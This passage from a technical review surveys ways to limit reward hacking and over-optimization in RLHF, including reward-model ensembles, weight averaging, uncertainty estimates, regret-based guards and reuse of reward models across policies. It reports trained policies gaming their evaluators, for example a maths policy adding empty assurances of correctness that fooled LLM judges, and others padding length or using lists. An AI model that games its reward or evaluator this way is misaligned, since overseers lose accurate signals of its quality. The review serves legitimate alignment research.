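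For best-of-n with n up to 12,500 and 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score over that of the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalized rules showed no over-optimization, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Over-optimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two pessimistic rules reduced it but did not eliminate it. Adding a small penalty of β = 0.01 removed the rest without noticeably lowering performance. With a single reward model, eliminating over-optimization took a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered performance significantly.

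Disagreement among members helps explain the difference between the rules. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5-fold when PPO optimized the mean alone, but only about 20% when a variance penalty was added. The policy trained on the mean apparently moved toward responses that only some members overrated.

Ensembles of four reward models worked noticeably better than ensembles of three, and a fifth model added little. Ensembles still helped when the reward models had 1.3 billion parameters, nearly as many as the policy, and when Coste and colleagues varied the amount of training data.

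The noise in this experiment favored ensembles, because randomly flipped labels give the members no common bias. When human labelers share a bias, such as the preference for agreement described earlier, every member learns it.

### Pretraining seeds and shared errors

Eisenstein and colleagues, at Google, used human comparisons for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They wanted to know how different the members of an ensemble have to be. They pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each model five times as a reward model.

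The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet in best-of-16, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different responses more than half the time.

Ensembles with different pretraining seeds did better than ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds. In best-of-n selection of summaries, the win rate against the initial policy was 85.3% for the average single reward model, 87.3% for an ensemble with five fine-tuning seeds and 90% for one with five pretraining seeds. The choice of scoring rule mattered little, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the worst-case rule was generally inferior.

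The ensembles also improved reinforcement learning, but the measured amount of over-optimization depended on which model judged the outputs. When the judge was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble members, quality fell under a pretraining ensemble only if the members were the smallest size. Measured over-optimization was greater when the judge was a PaLM 2 model that had not been trained on those comparisons. The larger T5 model probably shared some of the members' errors, which is a risk with any learned gold model.

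Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for patterns that the policies had learned from pretraining ensembles. On the assistant task, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses in the training data, but about 50% of the policies' responses after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes factual mistakes less likely but the summaries less useful. Policies trained on individual ensemble members showed similar patterns, so averaging the members could not remove them.

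### What disagreement cannot detect

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain these failures by splitting each member's error on a response into two parts, c + uᵢ. The part c is common to all members, and uᵢ belongs to member i alone. If the parts are independent and the uᵢ have equal variance, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/k,

average disagreement = ((k − 1)/k) · Var(u).

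Adding members to an ensemble does not remove the error they all share from the mean score, and that error does not appear in their disagreement. If the errors of any two members have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five members reduces the variance only as much as averaging 1.7 independent ones would, and no number of members can reduce it more than two independent ones would.

No rule can recover the common error c from the scores alone. Each score is true quality plus error, so if the true quality of each response y were higher by some amount h(y) and every member's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would not change. Finding c requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as new human judgments or a program that checks answers.

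More training data can make the disagreement more misleading. It brings the members closer together, which shrinks uᵢ, but if the labels are biased toward flattering answers, c stays the same. The members then agree closely on scores that reflect the labelers' bias. Eisenstein and colleagues point to a related problem with unusual responses. Ensemble members tend to disagree near the boundary between good and bad responses, but far from the training data they may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

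Ensemble members can also disagree strongly where it does no harm. If they all score a response below the policy's average, training makes that response less likely however much their scores differ. They may also disagree widely about an excellent response because it is unlike anything in the data. A pessimistic rule lowers that response's score, but underrating a good response is also a harmful error under the regret formula.

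### Weight averaging and cheaper estimates

An ensemble of five large reward models takes about five times the memory and computation of one. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calls this prohibitive for training large models online, and much of the later work looks for substitutes that use less.

Weight-averaged reward models (WARM), which Ramé and colleagues introduced in 2024, average the members' parameters instead of their scores, producing a single network that takes no more compute to run than one member. Its score is close to the members' mean score if their parameters are close enough that scores change almost linearly between them. Parameters are usually this close only when the members started from the same pretrained network, so the method cannot easily use the diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most valuable. As Hahami and colleagues point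 out, it also discards information about the members' disagreement, so a developer can't apply a variance penalty.

Ensemble members can also share most of the network and differ only in their output layers or their LoRA adapters, which are small sets of trainable weights added to a frozen model. Earlier research summarized in *UMM-RM* (2025) found that LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers. A Bayesian output layer needs only one model. If z is the network's internal representation of a response, the uncertainty of the response's score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where the matrix H summarizes how the compared responses differed in training. The uncertainty is large when z points in a direction along which the responses in the labeled pairs hardly differed. It therefore tends to be high for unfamiliar responses, but it can stay low when the reward model is biased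 along a direction that the training pairs cover well, such as length.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four of these methods, some of them on reward models with up to 32 billion parameters. None was consistently best. Results depended most on the model's size and whether it had already been trained as a reward model. Larger models brought diminishing returns, which the paper attributes to overconfidence. The comparison used fixed sets of responses, so it does not show which method best protects a policy during training.

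Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, estimate uncertainty in a quantity closer to the policy update, the sign of each response's advantage. A wrong sign makes training reinforce a response that it should discourage. For each response in a sampled group, they compute the smallest change to the output layer's weights that would flip the sign:

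Δ = |advantage| / (distance of z from the group's average z).

They then multiply the advantage by 1 − ε/Δ, where ε is the size of change they want to guard against. Suppose two responses both have an advantage of 0.5, but one is at distance 1 from the average and the other at distance 10. With ε = 0.04, the closer response keeps 92% of its advantage and the more distant one keeps 20%. In gold-model experiments on summaries and chatbot tasks, this method had the highest win rate in most settings, ahead of a variance-penalized ensemble. It needs neither extra reward models nor the original training data.

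### Evaluators from different model families

Models from different developers should differ more than copies of T5 with different seeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (Rentschler and Roberts, 2026) tested an ensemble of such models on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy that solved school mathematics problems. The reward was the log-probability that an evaluator would answer "Yes" when asked whether the solution was correct. When the policy served as its own evaluator, accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, but in a much longer run accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The policy had learned to add empty assurances that its answer was the only logical conclusion.

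Rentschler and Roberts then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward curve became smoother, but accuracy collapsed again because the policy had found templates that most of the evaluators accepted. Showing the evaluator the correct answer on 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse, with only a slight loss of accuracy. This worked much better than adding three evaluators, as one would expect if the evaluators' main error was shared. The experiment did not include a worst-case rule or a variance penalty, which might have delayed the collapse.

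Afrin and Shihab compared scoring rules on the same kind of problem, with five judges choosing among 32 answers from a small model. The full ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of five alternatives, including the worst-case rule and a variance penalty, differed detectably from the plain mean. The mean picked a correct answer on 10% of the test problems, although the 32 answers included a correct one on about 37%. The test had little power to separate the rules because it covered only 120 problems and the small model rarely answered correctly.

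### Guarding against regret

Pessimistic rules protect a policy against low true reward. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) propose protecting it against high regret instead. Their method requires only one reward model.

They start with a set of plausible rewards. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the lowest average cost of turning one into the other, and the set contains every distribution over reward functions within distance δ of the learned reward model. Because a policy's average reward depends only on the average reward of each response, the set has a simple description. For a prompt whose possible responses have scores r₁, …, r_n, it contains all true rewards s₁, …, s_n with

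|s₁ − r₁| + … + |s_n − r_n| ≤ δ.

A developer who guards against the worst-case value looks for the policy with the highest average reward under the least favorable s. An adversary does the most damage by lowering the reward of the most probable response by δ, so the objective is

(average score) − δ · (largest probability of any response).

The penalty depends only on how concentrated the policy is, and a large δ drives the policy toward giving every response the same probability, whatever their scores.

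The regret guard compares the policy with the best policy for the same s. If all responses might be 5 points worse than they look, the possible value falls by 5 but the regret doesn't change, because no other choice would have avoided the loss. The adversary's best move is now to raise the reward of a single response k that the policy neglects. The regret is then

r_k + δ · (1 − π_k) − (average score),

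and the policy minimizes the largest such value over all k.

The solution sets a threshold t. Each response other than the highest-scoring one gets probability (rᵢ − t)/δ if its score rᵢ is above t, and zero otherwise. The highest-scoring response gets the remaining probability. Raising δ lowers t, so the policy spreads probability first to the responses that score closest to the top one.

This example uses four responses with scores 3, 2, 1 and 0. The second-to-last column gives the average true reward if the scores are correct, and the last column gives it if the top two responses should be swapped, as with Model 2 in the earlier example.

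| δ | Guards against | Probabilities, highest score first | Scores correct | Best two swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | low value | 50%, 50%, 0%, 0% | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| 2 | high regret | 75%, 25%, 0%, 0% | 2.75 | 2.25 |
| 10 | low value | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10 | high regret | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 2.00 | 1.90 |

Wang and colleagues prove that if the reward model ranks all the responses correctly, the regret guard never gives a lower true reward than the value guard. But if the model swaps the best two responses and δ = 2, the value guard does better because it relies less on the ranking.

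A language model has too many possible responses for this calculation, so the practical algorithm adds a bonus to the reward of each response sampled in GRPO. The bonus is larger for responses with high scores and smaller for those the policy already produces often. The budget δ grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, on the assumption that the reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away.

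The experiments used a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 policy and a small reward model that agreed with the gold model on 85.7% of pairs. The table shows the largest improvement in gold score during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement in gold score |
|---|---|
| Regret guard, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 |
| GRPO | 1.27 |
| PPO | 1.20 |
| Regret guard, whole bonus to one response | 1.17 |
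| Ensemble, variance-penalized | 1.00 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 |
| Value guard | 0.79 |

The regret guard clearly beat the value guard, but its advantage over GRPO depended on the implementation. The version that gave the whole bonus to a single sampled response did worse than GRPO. Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to set the initial budget and tune the other settings. A developer without such a model would need human judgments instead.

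Both ensembles did worse than ordinary PPO, whereas Coste and colleagues found that pessimistic ensembles matched or beat a single reward model. One likely reason is that Coste and colleagues compared scores at the end of training, after the score with a single reward model had declined. Comparing peak scores gives ensembles no credit for preventing that decline. Peak scores are useful to a developer who can tell when to stop training; otherwise, the final score matters more.

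### Combining pessimism with a decision-aware loss

Ensembles change how the optimizer uses a reward, while a decision-aware loss changes what the reward model learns. Weighting comparisons by their relevance to the policy can reduce the bias of a misspecified reward model but adds noise, while averaging several reward models reduces noise but not the bias they share. A developer could therefore train each member of an ensemble with the weighted loss and optimize the policy against their mean reward. The staged method of Ackermann and colleagues is close to this, since its final policy reflects the sum of several reward models. A pessimistic reward model trained against an adversarial policy is another hybrid, because the training makes the scores themselves pessimistic.

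Disagreement could also help choose which responses people should label, but in a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which Afrin and Shihab cite, choosing comparisons by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. A decision-aware version would collect labels only where the disagreement could change which policy is best, as in the information-directed method described earlier. It would still miss any error that all the members share, so some of the labeling budget has to go to responses that the policy produces often and the members score similarly.

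## What happens when the policy or the optimizer changes

A reward model fitted to one policy and one optimizer can be badly wrong about responses that the policy rarely gives. These errors have almost no effect at first, but they matter once developers use the same reward model to train another policy or to optimize the original one harder.

Suppose a prompt has three responses, P, Q and R, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. A reward model scores P and Q correctly but gives R a score of 3. Policy 1 starts with probabilities 0.499, 0.5 and 0.001, and Policy 2 with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The table gives the average true reward before and after training to the KL-penalized optimum.

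| Policy | β | Before training | Trained on the true reward | Trained on the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 1 | 1.50 | 1.73 | 1.72 |
| Policy 1 | 0.1 | 1.50 | 2.00 | 0.04 |
| Policy 2 | 1 | 0.70 | 1.35 | 0.31 |

For Policy 1 at β = 1, the regret is only 0.008, so a decision-focused loss fitted to that case would barely correct the error. The same scores make Policy 2 worse than it was before training. They also ruin Policy 1 at β = 0.1, where R gets 98% of the probability.

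A Bradley-Terry model trained only on Policy 1's responses could make the same mistake, because R would hardly appear in its data. But when the labeled pairs come from many models, the Bradley-Terry loss gives a pair containing R the same weight as any other, while a loss weighted by Policy 1 would give it less.

### Training a fresh policy on a learned reward

In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested whether a reward model trained alongside one policy can train another. They trained the first policy, which they call the sampler, by repeatedly comparing samples of its behavior, refitting the reward model with the Bradley-Terry loss and improving the policy. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy, the relearner, from random parameters. A known reward function generated all the comparisons, so they could measure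 true performance.

On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues varied the sampler's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps while keeping the number of comparisons at 2,000. More training produced better samplers but worse relearners. They suggest that a sampler that quickly improves fills the dataset with comparisons of good running, so the reward model learns little about the clumsy movements a new policy has to get through first.

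McKinney and colleagues' other main test used a grid with two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. Samplers rarely visited the outside room, and single reward models sometimes gave places there very high scores by accident. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with true returns near zero. With an average of five reward models, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. Averaging hardly changed the samplers' performance, so a test on samplers alone would not have shown the benefit.

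McKinney and colleagues compared returns without setting a threshold for failure, so their results give no overall failure rate. In a smaller grid world, extra sampler training did not make relearning noticeably worse. They warn that the remedies may not work on larger tasks. Still, these failures occurred with the ordinary loss, so on-policy data can cause them without decision-focused weighting. Such weighting would probably make the failures more common by giving less weight to the few early comparisons of poor behavior.

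A reward model can start from a hand-written reward and learn only a correction from comparisons. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) learns this correction by comparing the current policy's behavior with a reference policy's. The loss keeps the correction near zero where the hand-written reward already ranks a pair correctly, and otherwise favors lowering the reward of the worse behavior. Like decision-focused training, this concentrates on errors the optimizer has found, but the hand-written reward still covers situations that no comparison reached. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer comparisons.

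### Rewards tuned to one algorithm

People who design rewards by hand often use trial and error, keeping whichever reward trains the best agent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked whether such rewards suit only the algorithm used to test them. They call a reward function overfit if another reward function does worse in the settings used for design but better across a wider range of settings.

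Booth and colleagues used a grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and its true score is the number of steps, out of 200 per episode, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. They tested 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, and ranked them by the true score the agent accumulated over training.

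The rankings were nearly unrelated across settings. Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.04 and 0.12 when the discount factor (how much future rewards count) or the learning rate changed. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.12 means two settings order 56% of pairs the same way, compared with 50% by chance. For 107 reward functions tested with different algorithms, the correlation was 0.25 between PPO and the related method A2C, and between −0.08 and 0.13 for every other pair of algorithms.

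Agents trained on one reward function stayed fed for about 46 steps per episode with DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, and for almost none with A2C. Booth and colleagues had chosen this reward function because the gap was large, and in 30 further runs the averages were about 28 and 3. Chance therefore explains part of the original difference. It probably lowers the rank correlations too, since each ranking used only ten runs per reward function. Scoring agents over all of training also favors reward functions that agents learn from quickly, and how quickly they learn depends heavily on the algorithm.

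People with reinforcement learning experience made the same mistake when Booth and colleagues asked 30 of them to design a reward for this task. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts, 15 had discarded a better one. The discarded reward kept the agent fed for at least four more steps per episode under at least one of three standard algorithms.

The study covers a single small task and no learned reward models, but it is relevant to the choice of outer objective. A reward model trained to give good results after a short run could likewise come to depend on the learning rate and algorithm. One trained on regret at the optimum would depend only on the starting policy and β, though the example above shows that even this dependence can cause problems.

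### Choosing among equally good models

In the example, any score for R up to 3 keeps Policy 1's regret below 0.01 at β = 1, so many reward models are almost equally good for that policy. This suggests a developer can reduce the problem by choosing among them based on how well they work with other policies or optimizers.

Sharma, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer*, developed this idea for models of an environment instead of reward models. Their agent plans with a learned model of how its actions change the environment, and the reward may change after the model has been trained. Let J_w(θ) be the true return of the policy planned with model θ under reward w, and let w₀ be the reward used in training. They look for the model that solves

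maximize the average of J_w(θ) over the plausible rewards w, subject to J_w₀(θ) ≥ m,

where m is the lowest acceptable return on the original reward. In practice, they replace the constraint with a weight λ on the original return. A very large λ gives ordinary decision-focused learning, and λ = 0 ignores any special role for the original reward.

In the simplest test, an agent's true step size is 1.5 in one direction and 5 in the other, but the model must use one number for both. The training reward depends only on the first direction, so ordinary decision-focused learning learns a value near 1.5. If the reward later includes the second direction, where there is a cliff, the agent underestimates its steps in that direction and goes over the edge. Training for a range of rewards found a compromise that lost almost nothing on the original reward.

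Sharma and colleagues then used a chemotherapy simulator, with rewards that trade tumor shrinkage against drug exposure. Several decision-focused models did equally well on the training reward but very differently on others. When patients could tolerate only four to six doses, treatment planned with the robust model shrank tumors by about 35%, compared with 20% for the ordinary decision-focused model. When patients could tolerate more, both models' treatments shrank tumors by about 50%. On hospital records of patients with low blood pressure, the robust model also had the best estimated returns when the reward changed.

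For reward models, the corresponding objective would average performance over several starting policies and values of β, while requiring a minimum performance on the policy that matters most. In the three-response example, including Policy 2 would force R's score down. Sharma and colleagues did not test this objective, and it would take a lot of compute for language models because each added policy is another inner training problem. It would also protect only against changes that someone thought to include.

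### Reusing reward models across language models

In PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues, accurate reward models improved a policy only slightly when the two had different origins. Of the 17 reward models tested, three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among 16 responses. Yet PPO with these three raised the Tulu policy's average test score from 54.1 to only 54.5–56.4. Nine less accurate reward models from Tulu's own lineage, trained on matching prompts, raised it to 59.5–60.7.

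The Llama and Tulu models come from the same pretrained network, so differences in later training were enough to cause the gap. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats from the policy and can only pick from responses the policy already generates, whereas PPO can keep moving toward whatever scores well. Malik and colleagues also found that reward models slightly favor text from their own base model or its relatives, but they did not show that this preference caused the poor PPO results.

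A reward model can also be reused successfully to train a new policy. In *rePIRL*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a policy together with a process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution as well as its result. The reward model learned to score solutions by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet above the policy's failed attempts. They then froze the reward model and used it as the only reward to train a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems. The new policy did about as well as one trained on checked answers. This is a mild test, because both policies and the reward model started from the same base model. The outside solutions may also have helped by showing the reward model good responses that its own policy did not produce.

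None of these reward models was trained with a decision-focused loss, so the evidence is about reusing reward models in general. It suggests that reuse is often safe within a model family but risky across families, even when the reward model has not been tuned to a particular policy.

### Scores that no longer state preferences

Bradley-Terry scores predict which responses people will prefer, but a score tuned for its effect on a policy does not have to. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces the distinction between a useful training reward and the designer's goals to 2009 work by Singh, Lewis and Barto.

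Their own best reward for a version of the food-and-water task gave 1.0 for being fed and thirsty but only 0.5 for being fed and not thirsty, although the designers valued the two states equally. Someone reading it as a statement of goals would wrongly conclude that they wanted a thirsty agent. Most of the experts in Booth and colleagues' study made the reverse mistake of choosing rewards by asking how good each state was. One of them ended up with a reward for which the best strategy was to stand at the water and drink forever.

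Decision-focused training distorted a readable model in the chemotherapy study. A model fitted for accuracy correctly learned that the next drug concentration depends on the current concentration and the dose. The decision-focused model added false effects of tumor size and time. Its typical error in predicting concentration was 3.94, compared with 0.14 for the model fitted for accuracy and 1.70 for the robust model.

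Minimizing exact regret does not always require distorting the scores. If the optimizer reaches the KL-penalized optimum, regret can be zero only when the scores are correct up to a constant for every response the reference policy can give. False scores are useful when the model cannot represent the correct ones or when training stops early, and they go uncorrected when the affected responses are rare. A developer who audits reward scores for bias, or uses them to filter data, would need to keep a separate model fitted to preferences.

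### Overfitting the outer evaluation

Bilevel training and similar methods revise a reward model according to how well its policies score on some evaluation. Repeated selection can then favor reward models whose policies scored well by chance. Suppose 20 reward models all produce equally good policies, and people judge each policy in 500 comparisons with a fixed opponent. The measured win rates have a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, so the policy with the highest score will look about 4 points better than it is. Testing that policy on new prompts would reveal the overestimate.

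New prompts do not help if the evaluation is flawed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares systems in which a language model writes a reward function, trains a policy on it, and revises the function after seeing the results. Two of the researchers rated videos of simulated robots. On a humanoid benchmark, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all 9 unnatural. Hand-scripted robots that hopped backward or rocked in place scored about as well, so the benchmark's reward was flawed, not only the search. In another task, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's arm while pressing with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

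The study had only two raters, too few to estimate how common such failures are. Their judgments of whether a task was complete correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on simple manipulation tasks but only 0.26 on the humanoid ones. A reward model for language models could similarly learn to produce policies that one particular judge rates highly. The natural check is to evaluate the final policy with a different judge, ideally people.

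### Where reuse is a problem

Public reward models are the most vulnerable to a change of policy, because their developers cannot know which policies others will train with them. The developers have no clear policy to design the loss for, so broad accuracy is a safer aim.

Reranking is vulnerable when a developer switches to a newer language model but keeps a reward model trained for the old one. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats this mismatch as a source of uncertainty separate from the reward model's own limitations. Accounting for both sources made the reward model's scores more accurate and led to better choices of responses. Reranking uses only the order of the scores, so it gains nothing from a reward tuned to make policy-gradient training faster.

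A long training run can lead a policy to behavior that its reward model can't score reliably, even if nobody replaces the policy or the optimizer. In one run described in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. According to the paper, the policy may have drifted too far from the behavior in the reward model's training data, or the 10,000 recorded attempts may have been too few. Training several reward models on different parts of the data did not reveal the problem, because all their scores kept rising.

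The objection is weak for a developer who trains a new reward model for each run and then discards it, because its scores only have to work for one starting policy and one set of training settings. The developer can reuse the loss, computing new weights for the new policy, and the labeled comparisons, which record what people chose and don't depend on any weighting. If the developer later wants to share the reward model, they can check it directly with McKinney and colleagues' test by freezing it, training a policy from a different starting point, and having people or another trusted judge evaluate the result.
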